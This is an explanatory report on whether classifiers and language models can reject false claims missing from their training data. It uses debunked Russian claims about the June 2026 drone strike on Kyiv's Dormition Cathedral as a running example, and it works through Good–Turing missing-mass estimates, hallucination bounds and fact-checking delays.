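# Can language models learn to reject misinformation they have never seen?

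## What it takes to reject a false claim never seen before

Misinformation means false or misleading claims in circulation, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Fact-checkers investigate claims one at a time and publish a verdict on each. Researchers gather these verdicts into curated corpora, finite collections of claims or articles each labeled true or false, and use them to train software to judge claims by itself. The software may be a classifier, which sorts texts into categories, or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write a correction as well as deliver a verdict. Both will be used on claims that nobody had made when researchers compiled the corpus.

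One such claim dates from 15 June 2026. In the early hours, Russia launched 70 missiles and 611 drones at Ukraine, and a drone hit the Dormition Cathedral of the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, an eleventh-century monastery in Kyiv, setting its roof on fire. By nine in the morning, the Russian defence ministry had blamed a missile from Ukraine's US-made Patriot air-defence system and suggested that Western countries had supplied expired missiles, according to *"Przeterminowane Patrioty". Kreml wymyślił, jak spłonęła Ławra Peczerska*, by the Polish fact-checking site Konkret24. The fact-checking project StopFake found Russian outlets asserting that President Zelensky had targeted heritage sites on purpose, "on British instructions", and others suggesting that someone had planted drone fragments on the roof in advance. Nearly three weeks later, Euronews's *AI images falsely claim Kyiv monastery strike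 was staged* (2026) debunked posts in several languages claiming that photographers had waited on rooftops for the strike. Training data collected before that morning could not contain any of these claims.

### Four ways to reject the monastery claim

A system might reject the Patriot story because it has stored the claim as false, because the claim resembles known falsehoods, because the claim conflicts with other information the system has learned, or because retrieved evidence contradicts it. The result looks the same in all four cases, but these mechanisms fail under different conditions, and improving one may not improve the others.

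A stored verdict is dependable only for a claim that a fact-checker has already examined, and on the morning of 15 June nobody had examined these. Each new version of a claim also needs its own verdict. Proof that no Patriot missile hit the cathedral does not settle whether photographers were waiting outside. A system can also apply a stored verdict to posts it does not cover. The news agency AFP had checked three images of the monastery, two purporting to show photographers setting up before the attack and one showing the cathedral in flames. All three appeared to carry a watermark that marks AI-generated or AI-edited pictures. Facebook and Instagram then cited AFP's check in "false information" labels on posts with authentic photographs and accurate accounts of the fire. Whether or not AFP was right about the three images, its verdict did not apply to those posts. Meta, which owns both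 platforms, blamed a technical error and removed the labels, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How one questionable photo fueled confusion over Russia's attack on Kyiv Lavra*.

In what this report calls "pattern generalisation", a system rejects a false claim absent from its training because the claim shares learnable features with false claims that were in it. The system needs no verdict on the new claim itself. The Patriot story clearly resembles an earlier claim. In July 2023, after the destruction at the Transfiguration Cathedral in Odesa, the Russian defence ministry denied responsibility and said the likely cause was "the fall of a Ukrainian anti-aircraft guided missile". PBS's *Russian strike on Odesa badly damages landmark cathedral of Ukrainian Orthodox Church* quotes this statement, though its headline blames Russia. A system trained on the Odesa claim, labelled false, would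 have features to recognise in the Kyiv claim: a damaged church, a Russian denial and a stray missile from the defending side. Human fact-checkers use similar patterns. StopFake, for example, says that Russia routinely attributes the results of its own strikes to Kyiv.

Claims of this form are sometimes true, so a system cannot simply reject them all. In November 2022 a missile killed two workers at a grain-drying facility in the Polish village of Przewodów. Poland and NATO judged that it was probably an air-defence missile launched to intercept a Russian barrage, and *Poland Says Missile That Killed 2 in 2022 Was Ukrainian* (The Moscow Times, 2023) reports that Polish prosecutors later concluded it was Ukrainian. In September 2025 Polish authorities first said that a Russian drone had probably hit a house in another village, Wyryki-Wola. *Polish missile likely hit house during Russian drone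 incursion, says minister* (Reuters, 2025) reports that a minister later conceded the object was likely a missile from a Polish aircraft trying to shoot the drones down. A system that had learnt to reject stories about stray defensive missiles would have raised a false alarm in both cases, treating a true claim as false.

Much therefore depends on which features a system learns. A system that had learnt to distrust the Russian defence ministry, but nothing about missiles, would have sorted the Kyiv, Odesa and Polish cases correctly, since Polish officials vouched for the Polish ones. But it would miss the Kyiv claim if an anonymous account repeated it without mentioning the ministry. StopFake points out that the Russian versions contradict each other (an accident of air defence, a deliberate demolition, planted wreckage). This is one of the best clues, but a system that judges each claim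 separately cannot use it.

General information from training can help a language model assess claims about an event missing from its training data. A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 would have no information about the events of 15 June 2026, but it would have a good deal about Russian drone attacks on Kyiv and what the monastery means to Orthodox believers. That background makes the story of a president ordering the destruction of his own country's shrines look very unlikely. The Patriot story remains plausible, because Ukraine does operate Patriots and interceptors do sometimes come down on buildings. General knowledge can only make such claims more or less probable. Reasoning about sources can help a little more. StopFake observes that the ministry named the weapon almost as soon as photographs of the fire were public, although its representatives had no access to the site.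 That is a good reason to give the statement little weight, but it does not establish what hit the roof.

For that, someone has to look at the evidence. Retrieval fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model, and there are now plenty about the monastery. The Security Service of Ukraine, in *SSU shows wreckage of 'Geran' drone used by russia*, described pieces of the fuselage and engine of a Geran-2, the Russian version of an Iranian attack drone, at the point of impact. StopFake adds that markings on some components led investigators to a factory zone inside Russia. The security service belongs to one side in the war, so testimony from elsewhere matters. UN News, in *Ukraine* (2026), also attributed the damage to Russian strikes. Okunev (2026), in *The Russian strike on the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra*, gives a journalist's first-hand account of only part of the attack.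 He arrived when the cathedral was already burning and watched a second drone clip one of the monastery's towers and explode against the building opposite. For the first impact, he relies on the wreckage and on the monks and neighbours he spoke to, all of whom said that a drone had hit the cathedral.

On the day of the strike, the same search would have found two governments contradicting each other. Reuters put Russia's denial, properly attributed, in its headline, *Russia says it did not strike Kyiv monastery* (2026). Ukraine had published photographs of the debris, but Reuters could not verify them independently, as the Cyprus Mail's *Historic Ukrainian monastery damaged, 10 people killed in Russian attacks* (2026) reported. CBS News's *Deadly Russian strikes leave landmark Ukraine cathedral in flames* noted that Russia had offered no evidence, so a careful system could have reported the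 claim as unsupported. Okunev's account was not published until ten days after the strike.

All four ways lead to the same answer, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them corrected the premise. Chatbots with web access may have found the fact-checks, so the result is little evidence of pattern generalisation.

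### Why a method trained on falsehoods has to generalise

The number of possible false claims is unlimited, and new ones appear faster than anyone can add them to a corpus. Training on labelled falsehoods, meaning false claims presented together with a statement that they are false, therefore cannot cover them all. It can teach a model to reject new false claims only if the model generalises from the ones in its training data. Proponents of this method report higher rejection of false claims, but they acknowledge its incomplete coverage as a limitation. Whether models generalise in this way, and how far, is an empirical question, and following the evidence requires a rough understanding of what training does.

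A classifier learns from examples labelled true or false. The program turns each text into a list of numbers, which may simply record which words occur in it, multiplies each number by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it then converts the sum s into a score p between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and treats p as the probability that the claim is false. During training, the program computes a penalty by comparing the score with the label. For a claim labelled false, the penalty is −log p, which is near 0 when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0; for a claim labelled true, it is −log(1 − p). The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty and repeats this for each example, usually going through the whole corpus several times. Larger classifiers put many layers of weights between the text and the score, but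 they learn the same way. Nothing in the procedure checks a claim against events. If "Patriot" occurs mainly in claims labelled false, its weight rises, and the word will count against the next claim that contains it, whether or not that claim is true.

Language models are first trained on a different task. Developers split a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens and train the model to predict each token from those before it. The penalty is −log p, where p is now the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Knowing facts helps a model predict text, so training stores many facts in its weights. Training also stores popular falsehoods, because they help the model predict text that repeats them. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

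Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. To teach a language model to reject misinformation, researchers can train it on the Odesa claim followed by a correction, along with many other such pairs, which makes corrections of this kind more probable. They hope the model will then correct the Kyiv claim too, but it might not. It may have learnt only that the Odesa claim is false, or it may have learnt to correct anything that looks like a claim, true or false.

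To tell these outcomes apart, researchers test models on held-out claims, which they keep out of training. The results depend heavily on how they choose those claims. Suppose a corpus compiled in July 2026 contains forty rewordings of the Patriot story. A random split will put some in the training set and some in the test set, so a model can score well by recognising a story it has already seen. Holding out all claims after a certain date or on a certain topic makes the test harder and much closer to real use. It exposes the model to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A detector trained on war propaganda faces such a shift when it is used on health rumours. So does a detector whose training examples of stray-missile stories were all false, when it is given the prosecutors' finding on Przewodów.

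### Telling claims apart, and merely doubting them

Studies of this subject tend to report the rejection rate, the share of false claims that a system refuses to endorse or corrects. This rate alone doesn't show how well a system tells false claims from true ones. Suppose two systems each reject 80% of false claims, but one also rejects 10% of true claims and the other rejects 60%. On a test of 500 false and 500 true claims, both reject 400 of the false ones. The first wrongly rejects 50 true claims and gets 85% of its answers right, while the second wrongly rejects 300 and gets 60% right. A program that called claims false at random 80% of the time would have about the same rejection rate as both systems and get about 50% of its answers right.

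That single figure combines two properties, discrimination and response bias. Discrimination is how well a system separates false claims from true ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims false, or to call them true, whatever their content. A classifier's operator can change the bias without changing discrimination by lowering the score at which the system calls a claim false. The system then rejects more claims, both false and true. Fine-tuning a language model only on falsehoods could have a similar effect, raising its rejection rate just as better discrimination would.

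Studies repeatedly use two measures of how well a system tells false claims from true ones. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. The Matthews correlation coefficient combines the numbers of false and true claims that a system rejects and accepts into one figure, with 0 being chance and 1 perfect. The two imaginary systems score about 0.70 and 0.22 on this coefficient.

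The gap between the two systems widens outside the laboratory, because most of what people write is not false. If 50 of every 1,000 claims are false, each system still rejects 40 of them. The first also rejects 95 true claims, so about three in ten of its rejections are correct. The second also rejects 570 true claims, so fewer than one in fifteen of its rejections are correct.

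## Why no list of false claims can be complete

No corpus can hold every false claim that people could make, so a system may have to generalise to reject claims that its corpus lacks. Multiplying the number of options for each part of one ordinary sentence shows that there are too many possible claims to list.

### One sentence form and its fillings

The template "On [date], [politician] [did something] in [city]" has four blanks. With 365 dates, 1,000 politicians, 200 cities and 50 acts, such as meeting an arms dealer or collapsing on stage, it produces 365 × 1,000 × 200 × 50 = 3.65 billion sentences. Even if each politician did exactly one of these things in exactly one of these cities every day of the year, only 365,000 of the sentences would be true. The other 3,649,635,000 would be false, or 9,999 for every true one.

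Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, gathered 251,590 fact-checks in 95 languages from Google's public feed and the websites of accredited fact-checking organisations. Even if all of them addressed falsehoods of this one form, they would cover only about one in 14,500. At 7,000 fact-checks a month, the collection's usual pace between March 2020 and March 2022, checking every falsehood of this form would take more than 43,000 years. Adding a slot for the politician's motive, with twenty possible fillings, would multiply that time by about twenty. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use a similar form (who ate what, when, where and why) and note that the vast majority of such sentences would be false if someone made them up at random. Grammar sets no limit on the number of clauses in a sentence, so the number of possible falsehoods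 has no limit. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, propose fine-tuning language models on labelled falsehoods, with a training corpus that held 1,611 false claims. They accept that the space of possible falsehoods is "unbounded".

The imbalance also makes a true statement more useful in a corpus than a false one. If only one of 10,000 possible sentences about what a politician did on one day is true, a reliable record of what happened rules out the other 9,999, while labeling one sentence "false" rules out only that sentence. A corpus that pairs each false claim with a correction can therefore hold far more information than one that only labels claims, provided the correction states what did happen, which fact-checkers cannot always establish.

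However, the count of 3.65 billion possible sentences doesn't by itself mean that a corpus must miss false claims people actually make. Nobody has ever said most of those sentences, and a corpus doesn't need to include falsehoods that nobody will ever tell. If people only ever repeated the same hundred false claims, a corpus of those hundred would be enough. Nor does the count make a new claim likely to be false. People mostly report what they have seen or read, so most of what they say can be true even when nearly all the possible sentences are false.

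The important measure of a corpus's incompleteness is the probability that the next false claim someone encounters is not in it. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

### Estimating what the corpus lacks

Nobody can count the claims they haven't seen, but it is possible to estimate how often such claims will turn up. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good worked on this estimation problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts. Biologists now use the same idea to work out how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation.

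Imagine a monitor who writes down every false claim she comes across, repeats included, until she has n observations. To find out how well her notebook covers the next claim, she can rehearse with the claims she already has. She covers up one observation and checks whether the rest of the notebook contains the same claim. If it does, the notebook would have covered that encounter. If it doesn't, the claim would have been new to her. She does this for each observation in turn. The ones that would have been new are exactly the singletons, the claims she has seen only once, so her estimate is

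missing mass ≈ number of claims seen exactly once / number of observations.

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of all claims not yet seen, is the number of claims seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, n. Let pᵢ be the probability that any one observation is claim i. After n independent observations, claim i is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all claims. Claim i appears exactly once with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities up and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate, the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two sums differ only in the exponent, because the estimate in effect checks each observation against the other n − 1, and the gap between them is never more than 1/n.

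Suppose 4,000 of the monitor's 10,000 observations are singletons and the other 6,000 are repeat sightings of 500 popular claims. Even after fact-checkers label all 4,500 claims, the missing mass is about 4,000/10,000, so roughly 40% of the false claims she meets next will be absent from the labelled corpus. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2003 guarantee on the accuracy of such estimates. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the estimate is within about five percentage points of the truth, whatever the distribution of claims.

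The guarantee limits the absolute error, not the relative error. It can distinguish 40% from 30%, but not 0.1% from 0.01%. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass has a reliably small relative error for every distribution. Certifying that a corpus is almost complete would therefore require an assumption about the claims it lacks.

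### Why news breaks the assumptions

The derivation requires the monitor to draw her observations randomly and independently from a fixed distribution, but news meets none of these conditions.

New events change the distribution of claims that people encounter. On 14 June 2026, the probability of meeting the claim that a Patriot missile had set fire to the Dormition Cathedral was zero. A day later, the claim was in international headlines. A list of claims that ended on the 14th could have supported a good estimate of the missing mass (the probability that the next claim is not on the list) for that day, but no estimate for the 15th. Kalai and Vempala, who build on the Good–Turing estimate, say that their model "requires a static world that does not change" and that the real world does change.

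Observations also depend on each other, because people post about what others have just posted. Suppose that in a feed, four posts in five repeat the story in the previous post, and the fifth is about a story picked at random from many millions. After 10,000 posts, the monitor has seen about 2,000 stories. Only about 400 of them appeared in a single post, so she estimates the missing mass at 4%. But one post in five still introduces a story she has never seen, and she has seen almost none of the millions of stories. *Just Wing It* (2024) analyses "sticky" sequences like this and finds that the error does not vanish, however long the sequence grows.

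Fact-checkers do not pick claims at random. Quelle and colleagues note that they tend to concentrate on high-profile viral claims, which leaves obscure ones under-represented. They also have good reason to skip claims that another fact-checker has already dealt with, although *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) found 1,070 debunks of such claims. The two habits push the estimate in opposite directions, because ignoring obscure claims removes singletons from the data, while avoiding repeats turns very common claims into singletons.

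In the collection by Quelle and colleagues, 88.2% of fact-checks matched no other. It would be a mistake to put that number into the formula and read the result, 88%, as the missing mass, because a claim that ten million people saw and one that two hundred people saw may each have a single fact-check, and the researchers had already removed exact duplicates. The figure also depends on what counts as the same claim. Their software turned each claim into a list of numbers and matched two fact-checks when the similarity of their lists exceeded 0.875, where 1 means identical. With the threshold at 0.8, the share without a match was 67.6%, and at 0.9 it was 92.9%.

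The missing mass of a real corpus of misinformation is unknown and cannot be determined from the corpus alone. A better estimate would need a random, frequently updated sample of what people encounter and a fixed rule for deciding when two posts make the same claim.

### Each label covers less than the one before

Even if the world stayed fixed and were well sampled, labellers would get diminishing returns, because the distribution of claims is heavy-tailed: a few circulate very widely and a great many hardly at all. Under Zipf's law, the best-known example of such a distribution, the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i, so the tenth most common claim is a tenth as common as the first. Suppose that a million false claims circulate and follow this law exactly, and that fact-checkers label them from most to least common.

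| Claims labelled | Share of encounters covered | Gain per 1,000 labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 52 points |
| 10,000 | 68% | 1.8 points |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.18 points |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.018 points |

Beyond the first 1,000 labels, each tenfold increase in the corpus adds the same sixteen percentage points of coverage. On average, a label added in the second row covers about a thirtieth as many encounters as one in the first, and in each later row a new label covers about a tenth as many as one in the row above. The table overstates what fact-checkers can achieve, because they cannot know the ranking in advance. If they label whatever turns up in a random sample, about 47% of encounters remain uncovered after 10,000 observations, 31% after 100,000 and 15% after a million.

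The missing mass can still be estimated well when the distribution has a heavy tail. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that for power laws, a family of heavy-tailed distributions, the Good–Turing estimate improves with sample size about as fast as any estimator could. But a heavy-tailed corpus keeps looking incomplete as it grows. Kalai and Vempala remark that in such collections a constant fraction of the distinct items often appears exactly once, no matter how large the collection becomes.

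The first row of the table is a good argument for keeping lists, because a thousand verdicts would cover half of all encounters. That coverage lasts only while the same claims remain the most common, and news keeps replacing them. A claim about this morning's missile strike can immediately rank among the most common claims of the day, where a missing label does the most harm.

### When finite examples settle infinitely many cases

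A learner can still judge an infinite number of cases correctly after seeing a finite number of examples, if one rule governs all the cases and the examples reveal it. Suppose the learner has to judge whether sentences like the earlier ones about politicians are grammatical. If it has picked up from a few thousand sentences that a singular subject takes "was", it can reject "On 3 March the mayor were in Lviv" and every other filling that breaks the rule, even with mayors and cities it has never come across.

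Some factual claims can also be judged by a general rule. Kalai and Vempala give the example 572 < 120523. Anyone who has learnt to compare numbers digit by digit can judge infinitely many such statements, nearly all of them new. Kalai and Vempala call these facts systematic and see no statistical reason for a language model to get them wrong. By contrast, whether the mayor was in Lviv on 3 March is an arbitrary fact, at least for a learner with no other information about the mayor, because no rule connects it to where other mayors were on other days.

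Learning theory measures this difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of items that rules in the family can divide into true and false in every possible combination. When the dimension is low, a modest number of examples is enough to determine how everything else is classified. If every combination of answers remains possible, knowing the answers for some items doesn't help classify the others.

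Kalai and colleagues describe three kinds of statement that differ in how easily a model can learn to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Misspelt greetings such as "How kan eye help?" are easy for a trained classifier to separate from correct ones. Birthdays have no pattern, so no classifier can learn from examples which ones are true. Statements about how many times a letter occurs in a word fall between these two. They follow a simple rule, but some models handle it badly. When asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. R1, a related model that works through problems step by step, counts letters reliably. A model can therefore fail on claims it has not seen because they share no pattern with the training claims, or because it is too weak to use the pattern they share.

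In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that seems at first to strongly support training on labelled falsehoods. Their detector must determine whether a language model ever produces a false statement. It is given a list of possible worlds, each of which makes certain statements true, but not told which world is the actual one. If it receives only true statements, one at a time, it can succeed only for lists where those statements would eventually identify the actual world. Few lists qualify, because a theory that includes every truth and some falsehoods is consistent with every true example. If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed eventually.

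The proof of the second result is much less encouraging than the result itself. Every possible statement eventually appears on the detector's list with its label, and the detector waits for one that is labelled false and that the model also produces. It never judges a statement before seeing the label, and it does not need the statements to follow any pattern. The theorem shows that negative labels carry information that true examples lack, but its guarantee depends on listing every possible statement, and in practice there are too many to list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector would need.

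### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

Two related theorems describe what happens when there is no rule to find. Both concern hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a language model itself produces, so they may not apply directly to other people's claims.

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal conditions for the model. The facts never change, and the training data consists of n independently drawn documents, each stating at most one fact and containing no errors. They then make three further assumptions.

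- False statements of the relevant kind far outnumber true ones.
- Once training is over, every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is the precise sense in which the facts are arbitrary.
- The model is calibrated, or nearly so. If it produces certain statements with a given probability, those statements turn up in real text with the same probability on average.

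The argument runs as follows. Some share of future documents will state facts that the training data lacks, and this share is the missing mass. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much probability as real text does. It cannot tell which of them are true, so it spreads the probability over all of them, and almost all of them are false. The model therefore hallucinates at a rate close to the missing mass, which the singletons estimate. In its simplest form the bound holds with probability of at least 99%:

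hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen exactly once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 10,000 documents in which 4,000 facts appear only once, and there are 10,000 possible hallucinations for every fact. The lower bound on its hallucination rate is then 0.40 − 0 − 0.03 − 0.07 = 0.30, so at least 30% of what it produces will be false, even though it never saw a false sentence in training. Facts that appear often in the training data do not add to the bound.

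Kalai and Vempala's result depends mainly on its assumption about unseen statements, and they show how that assumption can weaken. Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day. A model can learn that habit and predict a meal it has never read about, so the guarantee weakens if there are enough such people. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions in their result. A calibrated model must hallucinate once the missing mass exceeds an error term, and its rate of hallucination is then roughly the missing mass. In the controlled simulations of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that hallucination rose approximately in line with the share of facts seen once, as predicted. They could also disrupt this relationship by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, which made the model less well calibrated and in some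 cases halved its hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their version each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. For birthdays in a fixed format there are 364 wrong answers to one right one. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With probability of at least 99%,

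error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

where the number of wrong answers is the smallest for any question. Roughly speaking, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are not always negligible. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration they bring the 20% down to 18%, but with 10,000 examples the third term alone is 0.90 and the bound is empty. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple procedure that does about as well as the bound allows. It memorises every answer it has seen and, where it does not abstain, guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest.

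### What carries over to judging other people's claims

The singleton bound does not carry over to systems that judge claims. It depends on training a model to imitate the distribution of real text, because a calibrated model of this kind must keep producing statements it cannot verify. A system that judges claims can return "unverified" instead. Even for models that generate text, Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else does not hallucinate.

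One step in their proof does carry over. It concerns a yes-or-no task in which half the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. If the training data includes no information about a person's birthday, which of the 365 possible dates the classifier accepts cannot depend on which date is correct. We can therefore treat the correct date as if it were drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of the dates, a fifth of them. It then has a one-fifth probability of accepting the true date and the same probability of accepting a randomly chosen wrong date. On the balanced test it is right half the time, which is chance. The same calculation works for any number of accepted dates, so the AUC is 0.5. A larger model trained for longer on the same data would do no better, because the data does not contain the answer.

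Labelled falsehoods give a model little help in rejecting new false claims about people's birthdays. Learning that Anna was not born on 29 August rules out one of 365 dates for Anna and none for Ben. A correction that gives Anna's real birthday is enough to check any other claim about her birthday, but it doesn't help with claims about Ben's.

Such a classifier can still score well on a test that includes every possible claim. If it rejects every birthday it has not seen confirmed, it rejects all the false claims and is right about 364 of the 365 possible claims for each person, an accuracy of 99.7%. But people who mention a birthday mostly get it right, so in use nearly all the claims it rejected would be true. The counting argument makes it easy to commit this error and assume that a new claim is false because most possible claims are.

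The theorems also assume that errors are random, as they are in the yes-or-no task. People who invent or pass on false claims make choices, so misinformation need not be random. Suppose a hoaxer makes up birthdays and picks 1 January far too often. True birthdays would still have no pattern, but a classifier trained on his hoaxes could beat chance on people who were not in its training data by rating 1 January birthdays as more likely to be false. This works whenever falsehoods have some feature more often than truths do, even if the truths follow no rule.

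Closeness to a known falsehood is one such feature, and it links listing false claims with generalising from them. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good–Turing estimate by treating an item as covered if it lies within a set distance of one already observed. The estimate is then the share of observations with no other observation within that distance. Widening the distance can make the missing mass as small as desired. If every story about a defender's stray missile counted as one claim, the verdict on Odesa in 2023 would have covered Kyiv in 2026, but also the two Polish cases, where the story was true or probably true.

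Matching new claims to similar ones on a list helps only if similar claims tend to be true or false together. When Quelle and colleagues grouped fact-checks at similarity thresholds above 0.825, more than 90% of the fact-checks in a group shared the same verdict. But they note that fact-checkers rate most of what they examine as false, so this agreement is weak evidence. A better test would include true claims that closely resemble false ones, and a corpus of falsehoods contains few of those.

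No list of false claims can be complete because the supply is unlimited, but a model might still generalise from the claims it has seen. Raza and colleagues write that their method "must rely on pattern generalization", and they expect to find the patterns in wording, such as invented citations and questions with a false premise built in. Whether this works depends on how the people who spread falsehoods behave, which can change. For example, a classifier that relies on the hoaxer's use of 1 January will do no better than chance once the hoaxer learns to avoid that date.

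## How fast false claims spread and how fast they are checked

A false claim may be missing from a corpus because nobody will ever check it, or because nobody has checked it yet. A late label is still a problem if most people see the claim before the label arrives. A label reaches a deployed model in several stages: the claim appears and spreads, a fact-checker picks it and reaches a verdict, someone adds the verdict to a dataset, and developers train a model on the dataset and deploy it. Researchers have measured the stages up to the verdict fairly well, but there seem to be no published figures for the later ones.

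### From the first post to a verdict

Attention to a post fades within hours. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) estimated that a typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes. Misleading posts that attract corrections seem to last longer. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found an average half-life of 6.25 hours for such posts, though it counted reposts during the first 36 hours rather than views.

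Professional fact-checkers take days to respond to a rumour. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) searched for fact-checks of 135 rumours about the 2022 US midterm elections, which researchers had recorded as the rumours spread. They found fact-checks for only 63 of them (47%). The median first fact-check came four days after the rumour's first post, by which time 79% of the posts about it had already appeared. For about a third of the checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week. These delays include both the time before a fact-checker picked the rumour and the time spent checking it, and there seems to be no separate measurement of the two.

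Other estimates suggest that fact-checks appear earlier. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) covers claims checked in 2020 and finds that, on average, a claim has received 35% of its attention by the time of its first fact-check. Claims that circulate for months in many countries give fact-checkers more time than election rumours do, which may explain part of the difference. *Hoaxy* (2016) estimates that fact-checks are shared about 13 hours after fake news, but it relies on aggregate data and a limited number of examples.

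Community Notes, the correction system on X, takes less time than the four days in the election study. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note publicly once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The median time from a post to its first helpful note is 15.3 hours according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) and 18.1 hours according to Chuai and colleagues. Both averages are above 60 hours because some notes arrive very late. The system does worse in fast-moving crises. ISD, an organisation that researches disinformation, found that Community Notes struggled to keep pace during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024.

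For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours until the raters reach a verdict. It also reports that 87.9% of the notes never collect enough votes for any verdict.

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, while people still decide which ones it displays. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, built by the paper's own team at SpaceXAI. On posts where any other writer also proposes a note, the system submits the first one 60% of the time. Notes are written sooner as a result, but rating them takes as long as before. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026) found a median wait for a verdict of 6.0 hours for AI-written notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that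 was not statistically significant.

### How much exposure is left when the label arrives

A simple model turns these delays into a share of exposure. Suppose that attention to a claim halves every h hours, starting from its first appearance. After h hours, half of all the exposure it will ever get is over, and after 2h hours three quarters is over. If the label arrives after d hours,

share of exposure still to come = 2^(−d/h).

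As a hypothetical example, if attention to a post halves every 8 hours and the label arrives after 24 hours, attention has halved three times and 12.5% of the exposure is still to come. Chuai and colleagues measured a delay of 18.1 hours and a half-life of 6.25 hours, which would leave about 13%. This share depends heavily on the half-life. With the same 18.1-hour delay and the 80-minute half-life that Pfeffer and colleagues estimated for ordinary tweets, only about one view in 12,000 would come after the label.

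The formula can be tested against results from Chuai and colleagues. They estimated that displaying a note reduces a post's later reposts by 61.2% on average. If 13% of reposts are still to come, then by the formula the note should prevent about 8% of the total. They used a statistical model of each post's reposts and estimated a median reduction of 10.1% and an average of 14.9%. They also simulated every note appearing two hours after the post and found a reduction of 52.3%, while the formula gives 49%.

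The average is higher than the formula suggests mainly because delays vary, and early notes prevent far more exposure than late ones. If half of all notes arrive after 2 hours and half after 34, the average delay is 18 hours. If every note took 18 hours, 14% of exposure would still be to come when it arrived. But the early notes arrive with 80% still to come and the late ones with 2%, so the average is 41%. Speeding up some labels a lot can therefore prevent more exposure than speeding up all of them a little.

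A claim outlives the posts that make it because people keep writing new ones. In the election study, 21% of the posts about a typical rumour were still to come after four days. The formula gives that result if attention halves about every 43 hours. This is only a rough summary, since the rumours grew before they faded, typically peaking three days before the first fact-check. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, only about one repost in 42,000 would still be to come after four days. A late label can therefore affect much more of the spread if a system can apply it to every post that makes the claim.

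The formula counts only exposure that a label could prevent, but a late label can still inform people who have already seen the claim. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later received a note, but only after the note has been up for 24 hours. The formula also omits falsehoods aimed at machines, such as propaganda articles written for chatbots to find, which can mislead chatbots long after people have stopped reading them.

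### From a verdict to a trained model

A model cannot learn from a published verdict until someone adds it to a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) write in *Yesterday's News* that researchers collect misinformation datasets "well after the fact" and that online content changes much faster than developers can produce new models. Nobody seems to have measured how long a verdict typically takes to enter a training set, or how long the next model then takes to reach users.

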